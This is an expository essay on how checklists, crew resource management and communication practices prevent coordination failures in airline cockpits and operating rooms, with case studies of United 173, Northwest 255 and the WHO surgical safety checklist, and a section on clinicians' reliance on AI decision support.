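# Checklists and team coordination in aviation and medicine, and their use in teams that include AI

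## How skilled teams fail to coordinate, and the practices meant to prevent it

Airline flying, surgery and intensive care are high-reliability fields, where errors can kill and the people in charge organise the work to keep such errors rare. Highly trained staff can still fail to coordinate, so these fields have developed practices meant to prevent it. Crews and surgical teams run checklists, short fixed lists of steps that a team confirms at a set moment, usually aloud. They also script certain conversations and decide in advance who does what. Airlines teach much of this as crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to share information, divide tasks, challenge one another and use every available resource. CRM began in aviation and later spread to medicine. Some of these teams now also work with software that reads scans, suggests diagnoses or warns about a drug, and it isn't obvious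 which of the older practices still help when they do.

In an invented case, a woman comes in to have a section of bowel removed. The anaesthetist always gives an antibiotic before the incision, but today spends the last ten minutes beforehand dealing with a faulty monitor and does not give it. That morning the patient told a ward nurse that she had taken her blood thinner by mistake. The nurse meant to ring the operating room but did not, because the man in the next bed collapsed. Half an hour into the operation, a junior surgeon thinks the tissue is bleeding more than it should, but keeps quiet because the senior surgeon has done this hundreds of times. The senior surgeon and the anaesthetist each assume that the other has ordered blood. When a vessel tears, there is no blood for transfusion in the room, and the patient spends a week in intensive care with an infected wound.

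Nobody in that story lacked skill, but the team forgot the antibiotic, only one person knew about the blood thinner when the others needed to know, someone kept a doubt to themselves, and nobody was sure who should order blood. Checklists help teams remember steps, briefings and handover scripts help them share information, speaking-up rules encourage people to voice doubts, and assigned roles make clear who does each task. These practices overlap, since a good checklist helps a little with all four problems. The distinction is still useful because a team can fix one problem without fixing the others. A checklist item for antibiotics, for example, would not have alerted anyone to the blood thinner.

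### Two ways to use a checklist

People use checklists in two ways, which *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* calls Read-Do and Do-Confirm. In Read-Do, someone reads an item, does it and goes on to the next. In Do-Confirm, people do the work from memory and habit, then stop and go down the list to make sure they've done everything. Pilots call much the same methods do-lists and challenge-response lists, respectively.

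Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, explain that a do-list lacks the backup for memory that the challenge-response method provides. In challenge-response, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads an item from the card, both look at the switch or lever, and the other pilot calls back its state. This lets the pilots catch items they forgot and check each other's work. With a do-list, they set up each item as it is read, so they aren't using the list to check earlier work, and they can easily miss a mistake if something interrupts the reading.

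Do-Confirm only works for people who have a routine to confirm. *Designing Flightdeck Procedures* (Barshi, Mauro and colleagues, 2016) recommends it for normal flight, where crews repeat the same sequence until they know it by heart. Pilots rarely meet emergencies outside training, so for those the same guidance has them read each item and then do it, leaving nothing to memory. Such a do-list is longer because it has to contain every action. Some hospital teams mix the two methods. *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements* (Beaugé, Kusch and colleagues, 2026) describes lists for trauma rooms in which the leader verifies steps that the team has already done, while selected items are done as soon as someone reads them out.

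When the team runs the list also matters. Barshi and colleagues advise airlines to look for "pause points", short periods in which other work can stop. The crew controls the pace while the engines are running and the parking brake is still set, but has little control over it at the edge of the runway, so a long list belongs before taxiing and only a very short one just before take-off. In surgery, the time-out just before the incision is a pause point in which the whole team confirms patient, site, procedure and concerns. Barshi and colleagues also want a clear cue for starting the list, one person to lead it, and a spoken call at the end, since a colleague can easily miss a gesture like putting the card away. They warn that even with these measures, people who run the same list many times may say the words without paying attention.

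*Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* (Gillespie and Marshall, 2015) describes surgical checklists as memory aids and also as a way to get team members of different ranks talking to each other. It is much harder to see whether that conversation took place than whether someone ticked a box.

### Moving a fact from one person to another

The ward nurse in the invented case needed a set time to pass on what she knew, which a briefing provides. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) defines a brief as a short session before the work in which the team assigns essential roles and discusses what may go wrong. A huddle is an unplanned session held during the work when the plan needs adjusting.

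A handover is the transfer of information and responsibility for a patient or task from one person or shift to the next. I-PASS, a handover script described in AHRQ's *Tool* entry, has five parts. The sender says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists actions with a time and an owner for each, and explains what might happen next and how to respond. The receiver then summarises what they heard, asks questions and restates the main tasks. A tired team is probably most tempted to drop this last part, even though it reveals what the receiver missed or misunderstood. The script gives a nurse a place to mention that a patient takes a blood thinner, but she still has to remember it and think it worth mentioning.

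Closed-loop communication does a similar job for a single message. The receiver repeats it back, and the sender confirms that the receiver understood. In the operating room it might run like this:

"Maria, order two units of blood," says the anaesthetist. "Ordering two units of blood," says Maria. "Correct," says the anaesthetist.

*Improving teamwork and communication in the operating room* divides closed-loop communication into three parts: a directed call-out, which starts with the receiver's name, then a check-back, then closing the loop. The check-back has to repeat the content of the message. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* (Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues, 2024) does not count a bare "yes" as a read-back, which seems right, since a receiver who misheard a request for blood as "ten units" would also say yes. It allows for up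 to five messages in a loop, so that the loop can include the receiver's later report that she has ordered the blood. The team needs to know both that the request was understood and that it was carried out.

Closed-loop communication checks whether a message arrived intact, but not whether it was right. AHRQ's *Tool* entry on the check-back gives the example of a nurse who repeats a doctor's telephoned order for amoxicillin, including the dose, and hears "Correct." If the doctor had named the wrong dose, the nurse could have repeated it perfectly and the doctor could have confirmed it.

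### Doubts that nobody voices and tasks that nobody owns

The junior surgeon had the relevant observation and was standing next to the person who needed it, but did not speak up, which means voicing a doubt or objection to someone, often someone more senior, in time for it to matter. AHRQ's *Tool* entry on the two-challenge rule describes a procedure that human-factors experts first developed for airline captains. A team member whose concern gets no response voices it again, at least twice in all. If the answer still isn't acceptable, the team member takes stronger action and, where necessary, goes to a supervisor or further up the chain of command. The person who hears the concern has to acknowledge it. AHRQ advises teams to reserve the rule for situations with a high risk of harm.

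Under such a rule, the junior surgeon no longer has to work out alone whether a second objection would be rude, because both people have learned that repeating a challenge is part of the job. But taking a concern up the chain of command uses time that a bleeding patient may not have, and in many operating rooms the person whose judgement is in doubt is already the most senior one present. AHRQ also says that any team member who discovers an essential safety breach should have the power to stop the work at once, and this wider provision probably matters more in those cases.

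To prevent a failure like the unordered blood, somebody has to give the task to a named person, and everyone else has to know who it is. AHRQ's *Section 1* of its team-leadership material lists assigning tasks among the leader's responsibilities. Beaugé and colleagues measure whether team members know who has each task by asking each member of a trauma team who is responsible for it and scoring how far the answers agree. Researchers call this kind of common understanding a shared mental model. In the invented case, the surgeon and the anaesthetist would have given different answers about the blood, so the questionnaire would have revealed the problem before the operation.

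### When software joins the team

An AI team member is an AI system that performs a defined part of a team's task and exchanges information with the team's human members. A program that reads every scan and marks suspicious areas for a radiologist would count, but an ordinary heart monitor would not. The difference matters because, as Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?*, conventional instruments supply data that a clinician interprets, whereas AI systems supply interpretations, which enter the clinician's deliberation directly. Calling the software a "member" doesn't mean that it carries responsibility as a nurse or a first officer does.

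*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes trust in automated advice, which is a psychological state, from reliance on it, which is a behaviour. A doctor who distrusts a program may still rely on it, accepting its suggestion at the end of a long shift to save time.

Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how often it is right in the case at hand. Some researchers reserve "calibrated trust" for the attitude and "appropriate reliance" for the behaviour. But *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that they measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the system's advice.

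The words "in the case at hand" matter in that definition because a doctor can accept a program's advice at a rate that matches its accuracy and still rely on it badly. If a program is right in 90 cases out of 100, a doctor who accepts all its advice makes 10 errors. Another doctor, knowing the program's accuracy, rejects 10 recommendations at random. On average, this doctor rejects 9 good recommendations and 1 bad one, and accepts the other 9 bad ones. If rejecting good advice leads to a wrong decision and rejecting bad advice to a right one, that makes 18 errors. Being able to tell good advice from bad would reduce them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a similar definition, in which over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

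Sánchez proposes that a well-calibrated clinician thinks of possible diagnoses before looking at the program's suggestion, gives that suggestion no more weight than it deserves alongside the other evidence, and investigates further when it conflicts with their own diagnoses. A poorly calibrated clinician starts from the program's output and defers to it when they disagree. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a scale and does not claim to have observed clinicians who fit either type exactly.

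Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite other available evidence, or to miss a problem that the automation fails to flag even though other evidence could reveal it. Suppose the invented operating room had a drug-safety program. If the program recommends the wrong dose of antibiotic and the anaesthetist gives it, that is an error of commission. If the program shows no warning about the blood thinner because nobody entered it in the record, the anaesthetist might take the clear screen to mean that there is nothing to look for and not ask the patient, who is awake and able to answer. That is an error of omission. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older formal definition, by Mosier and colleagues, that draws the same distinction and attributes both errors to people using automated cues in place of vigilant searching.

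Errors of omission seem harder to guard against than errors caused by wrong advice, because a colleague can question advice that appears on the screen, while a missing warning gives nobody a reason to stop. Omissions are also harder to study, since people overlook things even when they work without software. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* therefore included a control condition in which participants prescribed without decision support, and only errors beyond that baseline count as evidence of automation bias.

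Alert fatigue is the habit of ignoring warnings after receiving too many of little value. *Deciding with the machine* describes two hospital scenes. In one, a nurse who has seen dozens of false alarms over several weeks dismisses another sepsis alert by reflex. In the other, a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing. A hospital can't fix both problems by changing the number of alerts, because fewer alerts would help the nurse but give the novice more chances to mistake the lack of an alert for a sign that the patient is fine.

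### How researchers test whether a practice works

A process measure records whether a step was done well, and an outcome measure records what happened to the patient or flight. In the invented case, the timing of the antibiotic is a process measure and the wound infection is an outcome measure. Everybody cares about outcomes, but bad ones are rare in high-reliability fields. Pizzi, Goldfarb and Nash, in *Crew Resource Management and its Applications in Medicine*, found that studies of CRM in commercial aviation had not used accident rates. Accidents were too few, and reports of near misses were voluntary, so researchers used attitude surveys and trained observers' ratings of crews at work.

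Surgery has more deaths to count, but a single hospital still has few. Gillespie and Marshall give estimates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent for deaths associated with surgery in industrialised countries. At 0.5 percent, a hospital that performs 4,000 operations a year would expect 20 deaths, and chance alone would commonly move that figure by four or five in either direction. If a new practice prevented one death in five, the expected number would fall to 16, a drop too small to detect in one year's count. Process measures give an answer sooner, but a team can complete every step on paper and still harm just as many patients.

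The simplest design is the before-and-after study, which compares the same hospital or airline before and after it adopts a practice. Because each institution is compared with itself, stable differences between institutions can't explain the result, but other changes over the same period might, such as new equipment, healthier patients or a general improvement already under way. Pizzi and colleagues would draw no conclusion about crew training from one such comparison of naval aviation mishaps, because it had no controls and no adjustment for other differences. A hospital that adopts a checklist after an unusually bad year will also probably do better the next year whatever it does, because part of the bad year was bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can easily be mistaken for an effect of the checklist.

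A cluster-randomised trial addresses these problems by randomly assigning whole teams, wards or hospitals to the practice or to a control group. Trends and regression to the mean should then affect both groups alike, and keen hospitals can't choose to be in the group that gets the practice. Researchers don't usually randomise individual patients, because a surgical team that has learned to speak up can't unlearn it for the next patient. The number of clusters limits the strength of the evidence, even when there are many patients. In a trial with ten thousand patients but only six hospitals, one unusual hospital can skew the result.

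What the control group receives also matters. Beaugé and colleagues assigned 29 trauma teams from six hospitals to two groups by coin toss. Both groups had a day of simulation training, but only one group's training included checklists. Comparing the groups can therefore isolate what the checklists add, but not whether the training itself works, since every team received it.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site begins without the practice, and sites adopt it one at a time or in groups, at randomly assigned times, until all of them have it. Hospital managers tend to like this design because no site misses out and a small team of trainers can move from place to place. During the rollout, researchers can compare sites that have started with sites that are still waiting, which separates the effect of the practice from trends that all the sites share. The analysis has to adjust for calendar time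 because the months with the practice fall mostly late in the trial and the months without it mostly early. The results can still mislead if trends differ between sites, or if a local event coincides with the practice, such as a new head of surgery arriving in the same month as the checklist.

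## Checklists and crew training in airline cockpits

Most of these practices developed in airline cockpits, largely in response to accidents in which a trained crew crashed an aircraft that could still fly. Two American accidents are especially useful to study because the cockpit recordings survived and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, examined them in detail. In one, the crew repeatedly discussed the problem that led to the crash, while in the other neither pilot noticed the problem.

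### United 173

United Airlines Flight 173 reached Portland, Oregon, on the evening of 28 December 1978 with 189 people on board. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they heard a thump, the aircraft swung to the right, and only the nose gear's green light came on. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) traced this to a corroded part, which had let the right main gear fall freely and disable a switch. The gear was down, and when the flight engineer, who managed the aircraft's systems, checked the mechanical indicators on the wings, they showed both main legs locked. Under United's manual, the captain could now land at his discretion.

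He chose to circle while the flight attendants prepared the cabin for an evacuation. At about 5:38 pm he radioed United's maintenance staff, who confirmed that the crew had done everything possible about the gear. The NTSB thought he could have tried to land after that call. But he did not tell the flight attendants how much time they had, which is a step on United's list for preparing an evacuation.

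The aircraft had started circling at about 5:12 pm with some 13,300 pounds of fuel. It burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it had enough for about an hour, and it crashed at about 6:15 pm.

All three men in the cockpit knew roughly how much fuel they had. Shortly before 5:49 pm the first officer asked the flight engineer, who answered "Five thousand," and then the captain, who said "Five." The first officer repeated "Five." The read-back was correct but didn't help, because nobody said that 5,000 pounds would last about 23 minutes. Soon afterwards the captain asked for a landing weight based on another fifteen minutes in the air, with three or four thousand pounds left. The flight engineer objected that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here." He was right, since about 1,700 pounds would have remained, but he then worked out the figures with 3,000 pounds as asked.

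The first officer asked about fuel again and was told that 4,000 pounds remained. The captain sent the flight engineer to check on the cabin. The engineer returned about four minutes later, described the passengers' mood and said they had "about three on the fuel and that's it." The captain said "Okay" and began explaining what to do if the landing gear collapsed. The crew then talked more about brakes and warning horns. The first engine failed as the captain was telling the first flight attendant that they would land in about five minutes. The first officer said they were losing an engine, and the captain asked, "Why?" Ten people died in the crash, including the flight engineer.

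The NTSB mainly blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and respond to the warnings. It also noted that the first officer did not say outright that they had to land until after the first engine had stopped, and that apparently nobody had the job of watching the fuel. Giving one person that job, with a deadline for turning towards the airport, would probably have saved the flight. Training the captain's two crewmates to speak up might also have saved it, but that is less certain because the NTSB could not tell whether they had failed to grasp how serious the problem was or had understood but failed to get it across. Assertiveness training only helps with the second problem.

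### Northwest 255

Northwest Airlines Flight 255 took off from Detroit on 16 August 1987 with its flaps and slats retracted. Flaps and slats are movable panels on the back and front edges of the wing, and an airliner needs them extended to fly at take-off speeds. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), the aircraft left the ground late, rolled from side to side and hit a light pole 37 feet above the ground. With the flaps and slats set properly, it would have passed about 600 feet above that point. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground.

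At Northwest, the first officer could extend the flaps soon after the aircraft left the ramp, without telling the captain. The taxi checklist was meant to confirm that the flaps were set. The captain was supposed to call for the checklist, and the first officer was supposed to ask about it if the captain took too long. The flaps were its first item, and both pilots had to look at the setting and say it aloud.

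Neither pilot started the checklist. Around the time the first officer would normally have moved the flap lever, he was listening to a new airport information broadcast. Then he had to look up whether the aircraft was light enough for a different runway, the shortest of the three. The captain missed a turn, and the controller had to give them a new route. By that point in the taxi, they would normally have finished the checklist, and the NTSB believed both pilots thought they had. It could not establish for certain why the first officer had not extended the flaps.

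Speaking up would not have helped here because nobody had noticed a problem. The checklist was meant to ensure that somebody looked at the flap indicator. An automatic take-off warning should also have sounded, but it had no electrical power, and investigators could not determine why.

The NTSB pointed out that the other lists used before take-off had natural cues, such as a closing door, the last engine starting or the line at the edge of the runway. Crews could run the taxi list at almost any time after the aircraft began moving. Until December 1986, eight months before the accident, the list for the edge of the runway had also included the flaps, but the airline removed them as a duplicate. Flight 255's crew ran most of that shortened list correctly, so the duplicate flap item might well have saved them.

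They had also drifted from the official checklist procedure. The captain called for only one checklist, and the first officer started the others on his own, so nothing backed up the first officer's memory when he was distracted. Colleagues described both pilots as professional and meticulous, and neither seemed surprised by the other's habits. The NTSB took this as a sign that other crews they had flown with worked the same way, though it had no direct evidence of that.

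### How a cockpit checklist is built

Wiener told investigators of the Detroit crash that he knew of no human-factors research on how to design a checklist. After the crash, the NTSB called for research on how to present checklists, and according to AINonline's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023), NASA took up the subject. The resulting report by Degani and Wiener is still worth reading for its account of how pilots actually use checklists.

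A challenge-and-response list has to make clear who does what. Northwest used asterisks to show this. An unmarked item belonged to the captain, one asterisk meant that the first officer both read and answered the item, and two asterisks, which the flaps item had, meant that both pilots had to check and answer.

The hardest part of designing a checklist is deciding what to leave out. Pilots use the term "killer items" for the few checks that could destroy the aircraft if missed, such as setting the flaps. A checklist limited to these would be quick to run but would miss many smaller errors. Including everything would be safer in theory, but pilots might stop running the list properly. Degani and Wiener found one airline whose lists for engine start, taxi and take-off on a short-haul jet came to 81 items. Its pilots, who might run these lists several times a day, told the researchers they were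 worried about poor checklist discipline. Two airlines that both flew the Boeing 757 had 50 and 13 items respectively between engine start and take-off, partly because they disagreed about how far to trust the aircraft's own monitoring.

Checklists also tend to grow. Twice at one airline, a 757 landed with flight attendants still standing in the aisle. The crew had relied on an automatic sign to alert the attendants, so a government inspector had pilots operate the sign by hand and added this step to the landing checklist. Degani and Wiener complain that managers use the checklist as a "dumping site" for problems like this. Each addition looks sensible on its own, but pilots come to take the whole list less seriously.

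A paper card also doesn't show how far the crew has got, so if a radio call interrupts the checklist, the pilots have to remember their place. Some airlines tell them to say "hold" and name the item where they stopped, but most pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they very rarely did. One airline has crews start again from the top, which is only practical if the list is short.

In 1983 an interruption of this kind stopped both engines of a Republic Airlines jet at 35,000 feet. A knob had come off the autopilot during take-off, and the distracted captain called for the climb checklist earlier than usual. The first officer began it, planning to pause before a later item until the captain called for the flaps. Then the captain called for them, a radio call came in, and the first officer resumed the list. He later thought he had probably left the pumps for the centre fuel tank off. The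 wing tanks ran dry, although the centre tank held all the fuel the engines needed. The crew switched on the pumps during the emergency descent, the engines restarted at about 12,000 feet, and the plane landed at Las Vegas.

A crew is more likely to reach the killer items before being interrupted if they come first on the checklist. This order doesn't help a crew that never starts the list, as in Detroit, where the flaps were already the first item. A firm cue to start the list and a second check near the runway address that problem better.

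### How pilots skip items

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline from the spare seat in the cockpit. The crews did not know exactly what the observers were looking for. The researchers also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read incident reports.

Some pilots ran the checklist from memory. At night, they took out the card but didn't turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card but left it in its slot while they recited the items. One flight engineer kept his list wedged in a crack at the edge of his panel for a whole trip.

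More often, crews said the right words without checking. The pilot answering gave the correct reply as soon as he heard the item, without looking at the switch, especially when the crew was busy before landing. The pilot reading kept his eyes on the card and did not check his colleague. Some crews read out several items at once and answered them together. Others set the switches as they read, instead of using the list to check what they had already done. At the end, many pilots mumbled the call that the list was complete, or just put the card away.

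Anyone listening to a recording of such a cockpit might think the crew had completed the checklist. This is a serious problem for studies that measure compliance by whether people said the words or ticked the boxes.

A few pilots seemed to know that their checking was poor. They rushed through the replies and then went back to look at the switches, or went through their own list from memory just before take-off. This is sensible, but it depends on a quiet moment afterwards, which a busy crew may not get.

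Degani and Wiener report these habits without giving rates, so the study doesn't show how common they were. It covered one airline in the late 1980s. But the pilots knew that someone was sitting behind them, and it seems unlikely that they were more careful without someone there.

The researchers also suggest that pilots upset by airline mergers unconsciously take out their anger on the checklist. They base this on their interviews, and it is much more speculative than their cockpit observations. A simpler explanation is that pilots run the list thousands of times, almost always find everything in order and gradually stop expecting to find a mistake.

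### What crew resource management added

The first officer of United 173 could not have learned from a checklist how to contradict his captain. After that accident, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to have airlines teach captains to involve their crews in decisions and teach other crew members to be assertive. Similar ideas were already under discussion. Pizzi and colleagues date the concept of CRM to a 1979 NASA workshop on human error in air crashes. According to *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, an earlier simulator study by Ruffell Smith had suggested that a captain's leadership and communication were correlated with the whole crew's performance.

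The first courses, in the 1980s, borrowed heavily from management training. As *Team Training in High-risk Contexts* explains, many airline pilots had come from the armed forces and were reluctant to question orders, so the courses were meant to make captains less authoritarian and first officers more assertive. Many pilots disliked the courses because they taught general ideas about leadership styles and little about what to do in a cockpit. After a NASA conference in 1986, trainers moved towards teaching specific behaviour that could be demonstrated, practised and marked.

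Much of that behaviour depends on a division of labour. The pilot flying controls the aircraft. The pilot monitoring usually handles the radio, reads the checklists and watches both the instruments and the other pilot. The captain and first officer can each take either role, and they can shift tasks when something goes wrong. For example, Shively and colleagues describe a captain who has the first officer both fly and talk to air traffic control so that the captain can work on the problem. Over Portland, the crew had part of this arrangement, with the first officer flying and the captain working on the landing gear, but nobody had the explicit job of watching the fuel.

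Monitoring is easier when people announce what they are about to do. In a routine called Verbalize, Verify, Monitor, a pilot states an intention, the other pilot confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. For example, a crew taxiing at an unfamiliar airport would call out each turn before reaching it.

Briefings give the crew a plan to monitor against. Before a flight, the captain goes over the likely threats, such as bad weather or an inexperienced colleague, and how the crew will handle them. Shively and colleagues also recommend a new briefing when conditions change. On United 173, the obvious time for one was the end of the radio call with maintenance. If the captain had said something like "We turn for the airport at six o'clock, whatever the state of the cabin," the other two men would have had a definite plan to hold him to.

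Graded assertiveness gives a junior pilot a series of steps for objecting more and more firmly. One common version, PACE, goes from a probe to an alert, then a challenge, then emergency action. On United 173, the first officer probed three times by asking "How much fuel have we got?" without moving on to an alert, such as "We run out of fuel in 18 minutes," or a challenge, such as "Captain, we have to turn for the airport now." The flight engineer's remark about running low came closer to an alert, but he did not follow it up. The steps help because a captain who has had the same training knows what a firmer objection means and is less likely to hear it as disrespect.

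To limit distraction, the sterile-cockpit rule has since 1981 barred US airline crews from conversation and activities unrelated to the safe operation of the aircraft during taxi, take-off and landing, and below 10,000 feet except in cruise. The NTSB found that the captain of Flight 255, six years after the rule took effect, started three conversations after pushback that were unrelated to the crew's duties. A first officer can enforce the rule only by telling the captain to stop talking, so it depends on willingness to speak up, as does the rest of CRM.

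### How often monitoring fails

In 1994 the NTSB published a safety study of 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which US airline crews played a part. In 31 of them (84 percent), crew members failed to adequately monitor or challenge one another's errors. Among the accidents with available data, 73 percent happened on the crew's first day together and 44 percent on its first flight together.

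The study included only flights that ended in accidents, so the 84 percent does not measure how often monitoring fails across all flights. When a colleague catches an error in time, there is usually no accident to study. The figure does show that many of these crews had a chance to stop the error, which makes monitoring a reasonable thing to train.

The figures for new crews also need a comparison, because airlines reshuffle crews constantly and a large share of safe flights therefore have pilots who have just met. In addition, a small simulator study described by Pizzi and colleagues found an advantage for newer crews. Barker and colleagues tested 17 military crews, all with CRM training. Crews that had flown together for less than six months made fewer minor errors than more established crews, and the two groups did not differ significantly in major errors. The researchers suggested that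 familiar crews might grow complacent. Both findings could be true, since crews with less than six months together may be well past their first day.

### Does CRM training work?

There is good evidence that CRM training changes the beliefs pilots report, and reasonably good evidence that it changes how they behave when observed. The largest study that Pizzi and colleagues review, by Helmreich and colleagues, covered more than 2,000 airline flights and simulator sessions. Instructors and examiners rated more crews above average, and fewer below average, after the crews were trained. The better pilots also tended to share attitudes such as accepting that their judgement got worse in an emergency and encouraging others to question them. But the study only compared ratings before and after training, and examiners who believe in the training may rate trained crews generously.

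*Team Training in High-risk Contexts* concludes from the overall pattern of evidence that CRM improves the margin of safety, as long as pilots consistently use what they learned. It concedes that critics can dispute each piece of evidence and that nobody has established an effect on accidents caused by human error. Pizzi and colleagues are more cautious, and say that the industry accepted CRM largely because it seemed sensible.

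Researchers can't easily tell from accident records whether CRM training has made flying safer, because accidents were already rare and much else changed while CRM was spreading. Jet engines and better instruments had cut mechanical failures before the first courses began, and automated controls became standard in new aircraft in the early 1990s. In the same decade, the FAA introduced a voluntary programme in which airlines taught CRM and technical flying together, so even if those crews clearly improved, researchers could not tell which part of the training was responsible. The FAA also eventually required CRM training at every commercial airline, which left no untrained airlines for comparison.

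In the naval comparison mentioned earlier, after the Navy introduced its version of the training, 70 percent of mishaps involving human error were still linked to the aircrew, much as before. Because this figure is a share of mishaps rather than a rate, it doesn't show whether mishaps became less frequent. If the training had halved every kind of mishap, the share would have stayed the same.

There is decent evidence that CRM improves teamwork in simulators and on observed flights, but not enough to say how many crashes it has prevented. It has probably prevented some, since the training closely targets the kind of failures behind accidents such as United 173. The benefits may not last, though. Pizzi and colleagues report that CRM habits fade even with repeated training, and that a small minority of pilots reject CRM.

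### What airlines have that hospitals often lack

Alongside the training course, airlines relied on the standard operating procedures they already had. As Shively and colleagues point out, these procedures let pilots who have never met quickly form a working crew. A pilot can notice that a colleague has skipped a step only if both know what the step should have been. In a hospital, by contrast, two surgeons may do the same operation in different ways, and a nurse who works with both has to learn which differences are habits and which are mistakes.

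The evidence that standardisation prevents accidents is weaker than people in aviation sometimes suggest. The NTSB cited a Boeing magazine article in which 16 percent of airlines had above-average rates of crew-caused accidents and accounted for over 80 percent of such accidents, while 80 percent of airlines had none in ten years. When asked what they did, a small group of airlines, most of them with good records, described strict procedures and tightly controlled wording. But accidents are so rare that many airlines would have none in ten years by luck, and some airlines with bad records may have had strict procedures too.

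Pilots also return regularly to the simulator, where an examiner can watch them handle an emergency without endangering anyone. The newer FAA programme ends with a whole crew flying a realistic scenario, and examiners mark teamwork as well as technical skill. In their last simulator checks, both pilots of Flight 255 had trained with an instructor in the other pilot's seat. The NTSB criticised this arrangement because an instructor who is acting as one of the pilots has little chance to observe how the crew works together. Regular assessments of this sort were not the norm in medicine when Pizzi and colleagues wrote their review in about 2001, which made CRM-style training harder and more expensive to evaluate there.

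The same review cites a survey by Sexton and colleagues in which 94 percent of airline crew members preferred flat hierarchies, compared with 55 percent of senior surgeons. Seventy percent of the surgeons said that they performed effectively at critical times even when tired, compared with 26 percent of pilots. The survey suggests that a hospital adopting a speaking-up rule would start with less agreement than an airline would about why the rule is needed. It can't show that CRM produced the difference in attitudes, since pilots and surgeons differ in many other ways.

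Pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs separately from the airlines and the regulator. US hospitals also collect incident reports, but they have no single national system like it. Pilots choose what to report, so the reports can't be used to work out how common an error is, but they do describe individual errors in detail. Degani and Wiener quote one about a captain whose airline had been taken over by a competitor about a year and a half earlier. The captain was taxiing on one engine to save fuel, and the new owner's rules did not allow the crew to complete the taxi checklist that way. They forgot to go back to it. As the captain advanced the power for take-off, a recorded voice called out "flaps/slats," the warning that had failed in Detroit after the same omission.

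## The surgical safety checklist in eight pilot hospitals, Ontario and Norway

Surgery, unlike airline flying, has enough deaths and complications for researchers to test directly whether a checklist saves lives. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for operating rooms, and thousands of hospitals adopted it after a pilot study reported that deaths had almost halved. A much larger study in Ontario then found no clear change in deaths. A randomised trial in Norway found far fewer complications but was inconclusive on deaths. Researchers still disagree about whether the checklist is less effective than the pilot suggested or whether teams don't use it properly. Recordings of operations show that teams' written records of the checklist can differ greatly from what they actually did.

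### Nineteen items at three pauses

Teams run the list aloud at three points in an operation. The first, called the sign-in, comes before the anaesthetic and needs at least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional. They confirm that the patient has verified their identity, the operation, the site and their consent, and that the site is marked if it needs to be. They check that a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is on the patient and working. They also make sure that everyone knows about any allergies and that someone has assessed the patient's airway. If the patient could lose half a litre of blood or more, they confirm that suitable drips and fluids are ready.

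The time-out takes place just before the incision and involves everyone in the room. They introduce themselves by name and role and confirm the patient, site and procedure. The surgeon goes over the critical steps, the likely length of the operation and the expected blood loss. Anaesthesia staff raise any concerns specific to the patient, and nurses raise any concerns about sterility and equipment. The team also confirms that any antibiotics the patient needs were given within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

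At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the name of the operation, the count of needles, sponges and instruments, the label on any specimen, and any equipment problems. The surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist then discuss what the patient will need during recovery.

In the invented bowel operation, the antibiotic item would have caught the missed dose, and the questions about blood loss would probably have led someone to ask who had ordered blood. No item mentions blood thinners, so the list would have helped there only if the patient or a nurse had used one of the pauses to mention them.

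### The pilot study

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist at eight hospitals, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. Each hospital chose one to four operating rooms, where a local data collector followed consecutive patients aged 16 or over who had any surgery except heart surgery. The investigators then told each hospital where its care fell short, helped it introduce the checklist over a week to a month, and collected the same data again. They followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after.

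The rate of death in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. Differences this large would rarely occur by chance. Much of the drop in complications came from fewer wound infections, while the rate of pneumonia did not fall.

The researchers also recorded whether staff carried out six safety steps: assessing the airway, using a pulse oximeter, placing adequate intravenous lines when they expected heavy bleeding, giving antibiotics on time, confirming the patient and site aloud, and counting sponges. Staff completed every applicable step for 34.2 percent of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7 percent after. The share of patients given antibiotics on time rose from 56 to 83 percent. Three hospitals had to change where staff gave the antibiotics, because doses due on the ward often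 came late.

This plausibly explains some of the benefit. One lower-income hospital raised timely antibiotic use from 30 to 96 percent, and its wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. But at one high-income hospital, staff carried out all six steps for 94 percent of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, and complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Perhaps the introductions and briefings made the difference there. The researchers could not measure how often those took place, so something unrelated to the checklist may also have changed.

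The study had no control group, so that possibility is hard to dismiss. The researchers decided against randomly assigning the checklist to some operating rooms because staff would have carried their new habits from room to room. They point out that the study took less than a year, which left little time for a general improvement in surgery to show up. They also chose the hospitals for geographical spread, so regression to the mean is less of a worry.

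People may also work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the results did not depend on whether a data collector was in the room, but staff could have known about the study either way. The data collectors also knew whether their hospital had started using the checklist, and they identified complications from charts and conversations with staff. Knowing this could have influenced how many complications they recorded, but hardly how many deaths.

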